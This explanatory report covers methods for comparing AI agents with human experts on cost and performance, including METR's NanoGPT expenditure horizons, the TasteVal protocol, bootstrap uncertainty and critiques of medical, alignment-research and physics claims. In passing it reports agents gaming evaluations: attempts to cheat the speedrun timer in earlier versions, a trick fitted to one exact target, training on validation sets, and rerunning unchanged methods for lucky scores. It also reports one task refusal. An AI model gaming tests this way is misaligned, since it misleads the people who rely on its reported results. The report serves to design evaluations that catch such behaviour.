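The expenditure horizon is $2,500, but a sensible laboratory would stop using this agent after the first $625, because beyond that point another dollar buys more improvement if it is spent on people. The maximum saving is therefore $625. METR considers this saving the better guide to an agent's economic value, but prefers the expenditure horizon as a headline figure because it is easier to explain and estimate.

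Each metric can mislead. Human-equivalent expenditure depends on the budget the evaluator chooses, and relative cost depends on the chosen score, ranging here from 5 to 0.5. The maximum saving assumes that people can take over where the agent stopped and make progress at their usual rate, which may be false if the agent leaves code that nobody understands.

The expenditure horizon is unstable when the two curves have similar slopes. It is also very sensitive to the estimated cost of human work, and in the example it grows with the square of that cost. If people needed $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon would be $400, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $40,000.

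### The price of human progress on NanoGPT

In July 2026 METR published the first estimates of expenditure horizons, using the NanoGPT speedrun. Contributors to this contest had cut the model's training time from about 45 minutes to under two, over 82 records. METR first had to work out how much these improvements had cost, because nobody had recorded the spending.

METR interviewed two people who had set 25 of the records between them. They gave detailed figures for six of them, which took about 142 hours in total and shortened training by a combined 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. Most of that time went on ideas that failed. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code changes and discussions behind the records and estimate the hours for each. Its estimates came to about 10 hours for each 1%, but they were too low for the six records from the interviews. For one small change, it estimated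 about seven hours, while the contributor reported 40, mostly spent on reading and experiments.

On those six records, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the model's, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The rate was fairly stable as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so METR drew the human curve as a straight line.

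METR calls the estimate highly uncertain. The correction factor comes from only six records, and its 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.62 would alone put the cost of a 1% improvement between about $1,600 and $3,900. Omissions also make the estimate too low. It excludes the research papers that contributors borrowed from and the time of people who tried but never set a record. METR also left out about 500 hours that one contributor reported spending over a year on thinking and discussing ideas, while its estimate for all contributors over two years is about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

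The human figure also excludes the cost of processors, which the agents' figure includes. This omission is fairly small, because the two contributors spent roughly $6,000 to $8,000 on processors for their 25 records, or about $280 per record, while the labour for a typical record in the interviews cost about $3,600.

### What the agents achieved

METR ran six models as agents, each working alone for up to five days with a budget of up to $10,000 for tokens and processors. They started from record 78, set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had access to 32 processors and could test its programs any number of times. The scaffold also prompted agents to continue when they tried to stop early.

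Earlier runs had started from a record set in 2024, and METR discarded them because the models appeared to recall later records. One model wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". METR found no sign that any model could recall records after number 78. METR also kept the timer and scoring code in files agents couldn't edit, because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task.

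Lucky timings were a serious risk because the agents tried so many programs. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. Even if none had been a real improvement, the best would have appeared about 0.6% faster than the starting program, assuming each measured time had a standard error of 0.2%. METR therefore ran every program that appeared to be an improvement at least 40 more times, along with the three best from each $500 of spending. After these reruns, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had no gains left, and the other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The largest confirmed improvements were about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

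METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes the project would accept. The maintainer would accept roughly 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data, which the model had found by measuring where time was going. Most of the other acceptable changes were small adjustments to settings, which the maintainer thought less useful for other models. One rejected trick stopped updating part of the network just before the network reached the target, and it worked only because the agent had fitted it to that exact target.

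The acceptable changes alone gave improvements of about 0.9% and 0.5%. At METR's rate, people would have charged roughly $2,250 and $1,250 for them, much less than the $10,000 limit on a run. A laboratory could not avoid this problem by running an agent for $1,000 and then running it again. METR's explanation is that an agent finds only certain kinds of improvement, so it has fewer left to find on a second run. The starting program already included some work by AI, which probably reduced the agents' gains for the same reason.

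METR also recalculated the horizons with different assumptions about the cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the assumption tenfold changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and GPT-5.5 is ahead under the lowest assumption. The $14,400 figure is also higher than the spending limit for a run, so it depends on extending the agent's curve beyond the data. METR argues that the models rank in roughly the same order in all three cases, and that the size of the speed-up is a steadier result than the horizon in dollars.

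The exact horizons are therefore unreliable, but there is much stronger evidence that these agents, working alone, stopped being good value after spending a small fraction of what people had spent on the project. An agent's horizon on one public contest is also a poor guide to research where progress comes in rare, large steps or is expensive to verify.

### When agents lead at every budget

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a results page from an AI company, covers all three and reports 153 runs on a related version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

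| Model | Share of the gap closed after 24 hours | Share closed by the best result | Length of run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

These are each model's best results and don't include dollar costs, so they can't be used to calculate an expenditure horizon. But in its first day, Fable 5 closed about two and a half times as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, the strongest model in METR's study, so METR's horizons were probably out of date within months.

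If this progress continues, agents may lead at every budget, and most of the metrics would then stop working. Suppose one agent reaches any score for a tenth of what people spend, and another does so for a hundredth. Both have an infinite expenditure horizon, and both have an unlimited maximum saving because the saving keeps growing with the budget, so neither metric can distinguish them. Relative cost still can, since it is 10 for the first agent and 100 for the second.

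Relative cost and human-equivalent expenditure also fail once agents pass the best score that people have reached at any price, because there is no human cost to compare. Evaluators can then measure what the next 1% of improvement costs with each agent, but this compares agents only with each other.

At that stage, it may be more useful to compare agents with people who use AI. The NanoGPT study left this combination out. If people use agents only where they help, people and agents together should do at least as well as either alone at every budget. But METR notes that an earlier study found people did worse with AI than without it.

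METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a first attempt to measure such a curve. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model, and METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth about $540 in wages, so Fable 5 would be cheaper overall if using it cost less than $540 more than using Opus 4.6. Everyone in the pilot had an AI model, so it didn't measure how much either model saved compared with working unaided.

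## Writing and running a matched-budget protocol

An evaluator can't match an agent and an expert on every resource, because an hour of their work costs very different amounts. In *TasteVal*, the test of judgement in designing AI experiments, an expert's run cost $9,123 on average, while a run by the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost $282. Each run could use 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Matching the two on cost would have given Opus 5.5 32 runs and up to 1,280 GPU-hours, compared with the expert's limit of 40. A designer therefore has to state which resources the protocol matches and which it leaves free, and work out whom each free resource favours.

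### A research run, step by step

*TasteVal*, published in October 2026, has eight tasks taken from the kind of work AI laboratories do. It splits the work between two roles to measure how well someone chooses experiments and interprets the results, separately from how well they write code. The Researcher, either a human expert or the model under test, describes each experiment in words. The Coder, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the programs. Every Researcher has the same Coder, which isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model.

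The designers keep the real tasks secret but published one they had decided not to use. The Researcher has about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million for training a small language model. The score is how well the trained model predicts good-quality text in each language. A run goes like this:

1. The Researcher proposes an experiment, for example giving every language an equal share of the text with no filtering.
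2. A monitoring model rejects the proposal if it is too vague, contains code or would reveal test data.
3. The Coder carries out the experiment and scores the result on a validation set and a hidden test set.
4. A second monitor checks the Coder's report for test scores and research advice.
5. The Researcher reads the report, including the validation score, and plans the next experiment.
6. The run ends after 40 GPU-hours or 120 clock hours, whichever comes first. It counts the test score of the submission that the Researcher marked as official.

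GPU time counts only while the GPU is working, so time spent thinking doesn't count. The Researcher can run only one experiment at a time. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and each model attempted it six times.

### The compute multiplier

The main result is a ratio of GPU time. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the designers compare them at the final score of the weaker run:

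compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach that score / model's GPU-hours to reach it

If the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours, and the model passes that score after 20 hours and finishes with 1.5, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes with 0.8, a score the expert reached after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The designers take geometric means over runs and then over tasks, so multipliers of 4 and ¼ on two tasks average to 1.

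The rule always counts the weaker side's whole budget, even if that side stopped improving early. In the first example, an expert who made no progress after hour 25 still counts as having needed 40 hours, which gives a multiplier of 2 instead of 1.25. When the model is the weaker side, the rule lowers its multiplier. In the second example, a model that reached 0.8 at hour 30 and then stalled would get 0.25 instead of 0.33.

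A model also gets no credit for exceeding the expert's best score, so the designers compare the newest models with an older one, Opus 5.0. They then convert the results using models that they can measure against both Opus 5.0 and the experts. The multiplier for Opus 5.5 depends partly on this conversion. The final scores in the last column below allow a more direct comparison, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert on each task scores 1.

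| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | – | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. Its multiplier of 2.3 corresponds to a final score only 14% better than the experts', because the last improvements in a run take a lot of GPU time. The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration.

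The multiplier depends on scores partway through a run, and METR (2026) warns that these can reflect how long the worker expects to have. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results vary between identical runs, which is sensible with 40 hours ahead but delays the early scores. When the designers cut all the runs short at various points, the multiplier for Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 from 10 hours onwards. This suggests that the choice of 40 hours had little effect on the multiplier, but experts who knew they had only 10 hours might have worked differently.

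### Whom the design favours

| Resource or rule | Experts | Models | Side it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU time | 40 hours | 40 hours | Neither |
| Attempts | Best of at least two people | Average of six runs | Experts |
| Money per run | $9,123 | $282 for Opus 5.5 | Experts |
| Thinking | Median of 67 hours' work | Unlimited tokens | Unclear |
| Preparation | 4 to 16 paid hours of reading | No separate preparation | Experts |
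| AI help with design | Banned | – | Models |

The rule on attempts gives the experts a large advantage. Each task had three experts on average. If a model's runs were exactly as good and as varied as theirs, the best of the three experts would still beat a single model run three times out of four. Opus 5.5 came out ahead despite this disadvantage, which makes its result more impressive.

The models had unlimited tokens. GPU time accounts for at most $100 of a run, so Opus 5.5 and all the supporting models together used roughly $180 worth of tokens. More thinking might have helped. When the designers made Opus 5.0 generate at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first, it used GPU time 1.38 times as efficiently but cost 53% more. The interval for that gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance. On four tasks for which the designers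 plotted scores against dollars, Opus 5.5 consistently outscored the experts at lower cost, so its expenditure horizon lay beyond the budgets they observed.

The clock limit mattered little, since no expert and only 1.3% of model runs reached it. For people, the 120-hour limit presumably counted working hours, because fitting the median 67 hours of work into 120 consecutive hours would have required more than 13 hours of work a day.

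The rules barred the experts from using AI to design or interpret experiments, so the result is weak evidence about whether Opus 5.5 would outperform researchers who already use AI this way. The rules also required every task to have a quick, reliable score. Much research lacks one, so the result may not extend to it.

The samples are also small, and the multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude from task to task, so one unusual task among eight can move the average a long way. Opus 5.5 is the highest scorer of 20 models, and the top score in a large group usually includes some luck. So the factor of 2.3 is a rough estimate, but there is good evidence that Opus 5.5 can match the best of two or three unaided specialists on tasks like these for far less money.

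### A protocol in nine steps

The steps below use an invented example in which a software company pays contractors to speed up slow programs and wants to know whether an agent could do the job.

1. Write the claim as a sentence that the results could contradict. The company's claim is: "With $1,000 per program, one run of the agent achieves at least as large a speed-up, on average, as one contractor." This fixes the resource, the number of tries, the people and the statistic.

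2. Choose the tasks and freeze them. The company draws 24 programs at random from recent jobs and removes any whose improved version is public. Before *TasteVal* used a task, a person tried to cheat its scoring program and then solved the task honestly. Tasks should also vary between runs where possible. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, wrote a script that replays a model's recorded clicks without looking at the screen. It scored 71.1% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that always start in the same state, while the model it copied scored 70.6%. On a benchmark that changes the data and appearance each time, the script scored 6.9%.

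3. Name the matched resource and list the others. The company matches money, including wages, tokens and processor time. It leaves clock time free, which favours the agent because copies can work in parallel, and records the hours on both sides. METR adds a resource that is easy to forget, the number of times a worker may query the scoring function. Someone who can test 600 programs against the score has more chance of a lucky result than someone who can test six.

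4. Set the attempts and the selection rule for each side. Three contractors and three agent runs work on each program, and the company averages each group's scores. The repeats serve to estimate the averages, so nobody picks a winner. If the agent writes several drafts within its $1,000 and chooses one, that counts as a single attempt, and the cost of choosing comes out of the same budget.

5. Freeze the scaffold, and give people a practice task in the environment they will use. Experts in *TasteVal* had 5.6 proposals rejected per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, and three quarters of the rejections were for vagueness. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last 10 GPU-hours than in the first 10, which suggests that they were learning what the monitor accepted. Rejections used no GPU time, but they did use the experts' working time.

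6. Tell both sides the same things about the budget and scoring. They should know how much they can spend, how much remains, and whether finishing early earns anything. METR asks people in its time-horizon tests to finish as quickly as possible, whereas *TasteVal* tells its Researchers to use all their GPU time. Either instruction can suit a study, but people and agents who receive different ones are doing different tasks. Information about scoring may matter even more. On four tasks, the designers of *TasteVal* withheld the scoring function and validation scores from Opus 5.0, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop could be chance, and the experts never took this harder version.

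7. Plan the checks for cheating. Workers on both sides should have no access to the test data or the scoring code, and the company should audit their final submissions by the same rules. In *TasteVal*, an auditing model read the full record of each run and people confirmed every violation it found. The most common one, a third of the total, was training on the validation set. If an official submission broke the rules, the valid submission with the best validation score replaced it. The auditor flagged no official submissions by the four highest-scoring models in the table. A company worried about deliberate cheating might prefer to score such runs as zero, but it has to decide before seeing who cheated.

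8. Write the analysis plan before the first scored run. It should say how to treat refusals, crashes and people who drop out. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight research tasks, and the designers treated the result as missing. Scoring everyone on the other seven gave almost the same multiplier, 2.25. The software company should count a refusal as no speed-up, because the program would still be slow. The plan should also define a technical fault. The designers of *TasteVal* regarded outages as important only if they blocked a run for more than 100 minutes in total, which happened in 0.8% of runs.

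9. Fix when each attempt ends and when the study ends. An attempt ends when the $1,000 is gone or the worker hands in a final program. The study ends after 72 contractor attempts and 72 agent runs, which cost at most $144,000. Evaluators who keep adding people until the result looks significant will eventually find a difference by luck. With five equally spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. If the company can't afford the full study, it should reduce the numbers before it starts.

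### Uncertainty over tasks, runs and people

An agent's average can change if evaluators repeat its runs or choose different tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two effects. With M tasks and N runs on each, the variance of the average success rate is

(τ² + w/N) / M

Here τ² measures how much the agent's true success rate varies between tasks, and w is the average variance of a single run on a task. More runs reduce only w/N, so even infinitely many would leave τ²/M, the uncertainty about untested tasks.

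*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a test in which a small coding agent had eight runs at each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10 and had mixed results on the other 35. In one session of 512 runs, four per task, about a fifth succeeded. The usual formula for independent runs gives that result a standard error of 1.75 points. This is too high for estimating how much a repeat on the same 128 tasks would vary, for which the right figure is about 1.0. It is too low for estimating how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind, for which the variance formula gives about 3.0.

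Bootstrap resampling applies the same idea to more complicated scores. The evaluator imitates a new study by drawing from the results at random, with replacement, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores form the interval. In simulations by D'Oro and colleagues, intervals from resampling only the runs contained the true value 17% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Resampling both the runs and the versions of each task raised this to 56%, and resampling the tasks as well raised it to 95%.

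A comparison with experts has to include the people too. Here are invented scores for four tasks, with three agent runs and three different experts on each:

| Task | Agent's runs | Experts | Difference between averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60, 70, 80 | 40, 50, 60 | 20 |
| B | 50, 50, 50 | 30, 60, 60 | 0 |
| C | 80, 90, 100 | 30, 50, 70 | 40 |
| D | 30, 40, 50 | 40, 50, 90 | −20 |

The agent leads by 10 points on average. To resample everything, the evaluator first draws four tasks, perhaps A, C, C and D. For each task drawn, the evaluator then draws three of its agent runs and three of its experts, again with replacement, and calculates the difference. The interval depends heavily on which levels vary:

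| What the evaluator resamples | Approximate 95% interval for the agent's lead |
| --- | --- |
| Runs | 6 to 14 |
| Runs and people | 0 to 20 |
| Runs, people and tasks | −14 to 34 |

The first interval supports a claim about only these four tasks and these twelve people. The second extends the claim to other experts on the same tasks. Only the last supports a general claim about experts and tasks of this kind, and it doesn't show whether the agents or the experts are ahead.

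*TasteVal* computes its intervals by resampling tasks and then runs, but it keeps the human results fixed. The range of 1.15 to 4.37 therefore doesn't reflect the possibility that a different 24 experts would have set a higher or lower standard. *HugAgent* (2025), a test of how well models predict individual people's reasoning, resamples its 54 participants because the spread between model runs doesn't cover uncertainty about who took part. When one person attempts several tasks, the evaluator should resample that person's scores as a group, since a strong expert tends to do well on all of them.

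Resampling works badly when the agent is compared with the best expert on each task. With three people on a task, a resample omits the best one 30% of the time and can never include anyone better, so it tends to set the human standard too low. The choice of human standard matters in the example, where the agent averages 62.5 and the best experts average 70. An evaluator who wants a trustworthy interval over people should use the average expert or recruit many more people for each task.

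*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives less weight to tasks from the same family, since ten variants of one puzzle provide less information than ten different puzzles. When the evaluator compares two agents, both should get the same resampled tasks each time, as in *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of agents that tune machine-learning settings. A draw of unusually hard tasks then lowers both scores, so much of its effect on the difference between them cancels out.

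Some studies deliberately hold the tasks fixed when estimating uncertainty. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, reports an interval of 0.305 to 0.326 from resampling three runs within each of its 26 tasks. This narrow interval describes the average on those tasks and, as the paper warns, does not predict the result of one new complete run.

The bootstrap is unreliable for very small samples. If an agent fails all three of its runs at a task, every resample also contains three failures, and the interval has zero width. For a success rate measured on a single task, D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which runs from 0 to about 56% when there are no successes in three runs. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats the bootstrap over 10 to 100 tasks as an approximation and checks it on simulated data with a known answer. That check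 is even more necessary in a study with only four or eight tasks.

Evaluators can use a pilot to decide where to spend the rest of their money. If the invented scores came from a pilot, the full interval would be 24 points either side of the average. Increasing the agent's runs from three to a hundred per task would leave the interval at about 24 points either side. Testing 23 tasks, with three runs and three experts on each, would reduce it to about 10.

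## Judging a published claim of expert-level or superhuman performance

Few readers can rerun a study, but most can check whether its headline follows from what the researchers did. The check has four steps:

1. Restate the claim so that it names the tasks, the people, the number of tries and any resource on which the two sides were equal. "AI beats doctors" might become "on 56 difficult published cases, one run of the system finds the right diagnosis more often than generalists working alone".
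2. Write down what each side could use: time, money, tools, attempts, feedback and preparation.
3. List what the report leaves out. In the *HumanVQA* audit, the researchers wrote "Not Specified" when a study had a human baseline but omitted a detail, and "N/A" only when it had no baseline. Readers should do the same, because a report that mentions no time limit may still have had one.
4. For each missing fact, work out what value would reverse the verdict, and ask whether that value is plausible.

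The last step matters most, because some verdicts are much easier to reverse than others. OpenAI's o1-ioi falls below gold level at the olympiad under the contest's limit of 50 submissions, and ARTEMIS with GPT-5 would drop a place if it lost one point for false reports. On Anthropic's hiring test, the model's lead over people disappears without the time limit.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of claims of superhuman language understanding, recommends publishing every participant's answers. Readers can then recalculate the human score using only the best or worst participant and see whether the conclusion changes. Few studies publish these answers, so readers usually have to work out which side each bias is likely to favor.

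| Missing fact | What may have happened | How the agent looks as a result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of runs | The developers reported the best of many | Better |
| Feedback | Only the agent saw its scores and could revise | Better |
| People's tools | Experts worked without their usual references or colleagues | Better |
| People's fields | Experts answered questions outside their specialty | Better |
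| Pay and motivation | People had little reason to keep trying | Better |
| People's time limit | Experts spent most of a short test reading | Better |
| Tuning of the scaffold | Engineers tuned it on the test tasks | Better |
| Checking and failed work | The cost comparison left them out | Better |
| The agent's budget | Many runs stopped at a limit | Worse |
| Human yardstick | The evaluators used the best of several people | Worse |
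| Quality of the answer key | Correct answers counted as wrong | Usually worse |
| Source of the human times | Somebody estimated them | Either |
| Task sets | The two sides did different tasks | Either |

One omission can outweigh all the others, so counting the rows on each side won't settle a claim. Each of the three studies below leaves something important unmatched, with different consequences.

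### Microsoft's diagnostic system and 21 physicians

In 2025 Microsoft announced MAI-DxO, a scaffold in which one language model plays five doctors who debate what to ask a patient and which tests to order. According to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians, and was more cost-effective. Fortune (2025) quoted the company's broader claim that in many aspects of clinical reasoning the system's capabilities "exceed those of any individual physician".

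*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 published cases into simulated consultations. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the answers and makes up plausible results for tests the file doesn't mention. Another model compares the diagnosis with the published one. The bill for each case is $300 per visit plus the US price of every test ordered.

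| | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians, on average | 19.9% | $2,963 | $14,900 |
| o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 | $10,000 |
| MAI-DxO with a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 | $3,000 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 | $8,400 |

Both versions of MAI-DxO in the table ran on o3. The version that scored 85.5% cost 2.4 times as much per case as the physicians, while the version that cost 19% less than the physicians scored 79.9%. A reader of the announcement could easily assume that a single version achieved both the higher score and the lower cost. The claim of cost-effectiveness still holds in the sense that both versions cost less per correct diagnosis than the physicians did. With o3, the scaffold mainly reduced cost, as o3 was nearly as accurate without it.

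The 21 physicians practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged haste. They spent 11.8 minutes per case on average. The paper doesn't report how the physicians were motivated to do well.

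The physicians could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. Nori and colleagues explain that the original cases are online, so a search could have found the answer, and that some search engines show AI-generated summaries. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objects that the physicians also went without textbooks and calls the test conditions artificial.

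The AI scores in the table cover all 304 cases, but the physicians saw only the 56 most recent. An appendix gives a fairer comparison on those 56 cases. A version of MAI-DxO diagnosed 47 of them correctly (83.9%, with a 95% interval of about 72% to 91%), while the best physician scored 41%.

References and more time would have to more than quadruple the physicians' average accuracy to reverse the result. If they only doubled it, the system would still lead by 44 points. Over-tuning is also an unlikely explanation, because the developers settled their methods before testing any version on the 56 cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The claim that the system outperforms unaided generalists on cases like these therefore stands.

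One difference in procedure made the agent look more expensive than it was. The agent could ask several questions or order several tests at once, while the physicians made one request at a time. When Nori and colleagues limited the agent to one request at a time, its accuracy stayed the same and its cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991 per case.

The claim about "any individual physician" is unsupported because the study included no specialists. A generalist who suspects a rare cancer would normally refer the patient to an oncologist, whose accuracy on that case could be far above 20%. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether such systems should be compared with whole hospital teams instead. The study's cases are poorly suited to that comparison. Scoring required a known diagnosis, so clinicians had already solved every case. A fair comparison with a hospital team would need cases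 that neither side had solved.

The study also can't show how the system would do in an ordinary clinic. None of the patients were healthy or had harmless conditions, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. A system that scores well here might still order expensive tests for people who don't need them.

### Research agents and the ideas of 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying under pressure, in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on the small model and received a score for how much of the gap between the untrained model's behaviour and perfect behaviour the method had closed.

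For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The best agent method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven.

| | Researchers | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers per failure | About four ideas, developed separately | Five agents that shared results |
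| Working time | Up to 8 hours per idea | Up to 48 hours each |
| Cost of labour | $150 an hour | About $4 an hour each |
| Training per method | About 30 minutes on one processor | The same |
| Methods scored per failure | About four | About 150 |
| Feedback before the final version | None | A score after every method |
| Who wrote the code | Chen and colleagues | The agents |

The agents had far more working time but no more money. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 processor-hours, or about $190 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. The search therefore cost about $1,150, not counting scoring or building the scaffold, while one human idea could cost $1,200.

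Feedback is a much bigger problem for the comparison. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. If they worked at a steady pace, they had scored about 20 methods by then. So in a typical search, the best of about four human ideas, written without any experiments, beat everything the agents found in their first 20 or so tries. With equal numbers of scored tries, the researchers would probably have been ahead on several of the failures.

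The scoring rule also made a lack of feedback a bigger disadvantage. A method scored zero if it failed to improve any one of the benchmarks for the failure it targeted, or if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. An agent that scored zero could find out why and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the ability check with a score above zero.

Chen and colleagues publish the best human idea for reducing deception alongside the agents' winning method. Both methods train the model to keep giving its own honest answers under pressure, and they differ mainly in their refinements. The researcher who proposed the human idea had described several settings as "starting values to tune", but had no chance to tune them. Ten more training runs would have cost about $13 in processor time. With those runs and a coding assistant, a researcher would quite plausibly have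 matched the agents, so the result does not support the claim that agents are better alignment researchers than people.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that current agents don't need a person's ideas to start this kind of search, but it doesn't show how well people would do running the search themselves.

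Luck also favours the agents, because their result is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Of 39 methods that Chen and colleagues excluded for cheating, 26 were unchanged methods that the agents had rerun in the hope of a higher score. Luck can't explain all the improvement, because the top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But this test compares the agents' methods with no training, so it doesn't show how much of their lead over the human ideas was luck.

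The result supports a narrower claim about cost. For roughly the price of one expert's working day, agents can find methods that beat an expert's untested written proposal. Chen and colleagues claim little more than this. They decline to treat the result as a direct comparison because the researchers could not iterate. They also acknowledge that taking the best of many scores introduces bias, and that researchers at leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

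### Fifty physics calculations and no timed expert

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem applies a method from a recent paper to a new case, and the answer is a number that nobody could guess. GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex with web access, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of $2.33. It solved 46 without web access, so most of its correct answers didn't depend on searching.

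Astra attempted each problem once, without hints, and nobody chose between several answers. Unlike many headline results, the score measures first-try reliability. With 50 problems, the 95% interval for the score runs from about 90% to almost 100%.

No human took the test. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert without AI would need about a day or less for a typical problem. They give a measured time for only one problem. It took a co-author, who was adapting a calculation from his own earlier paper, about a day, and they estimate that other experts would have needed several days. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators without a human baseline to explain how they obtained any expert judgements they rely on, and why these are a valid point of comparison. Chandra and colleagues could have partly met this requirement by asking every contributor how long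 their solution had taken.

An estimated time can still support a claim about cost if the gap is large enough. At an assumed $100 an hour, an expert's eight-hour day costs $800, about 340 times Astra's average cost. If the task really took only one hour, the expert would still cost 43 times as much. FrontierFinance underestimated the time for one type of task by a factor of two to three, and an error of that size would not change the conclusion here.

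Checking the answers could add much more to the cost. If an expert spends two hours checking each answer, the total rises to about $202, a quarter of the cost of doing the calculation by hand. If checking takes as long as the calculation, the saving disappears.

Astra was almost certainly faster as well, though the paper gives only a cut-off of eight hours for most problems. Astra wrote about 18,000 tokens per problem, which would take about six minutes at an assumed 50 tokens a second, plus the time to run its programs.

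The estimated time doesn't measure how often experts would get the right answer. But Astra missed only one problem, so even perfect experts could have beaten it by only one. The claim that it roughly matches experts on these 50 problems therefore holds without a human baseline. Chandra and colleagues also suggest that some models "may have already surpassed the best human researchers" at concrete calculations. Testing that claim requires a human score. Specialists working in their own fields could quite plausibly also solve 49 problems, in which case the claim would be false for this test.

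The corrections to the answer key are slight evidence that Astra is ahead. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the contributors then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be correct. The paper doesn't report how many answers this affected. If it was four, the original solutions were right on at most 46 of the 50 problems, and Astra would have scored 45 with the uncorrected key. However, the contributors weren't working under test conditions, so their error rate is not a human baseline.

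Rechecking only the disputed answers can also favour the agent. If Astra and a contributor made the same mistake, the answer would count as correct and nobody would recheck it. Two independent workers are unlikely to reach the same wrong number, but some contributors used AI to help solve their problems, which makes a shared mistake more likely. Chandra and colleagues also found that two questions were ambiguous, and they accepted the agents' interpretations. Counting both as failures would lower Astra's score to 47, which is still very high.

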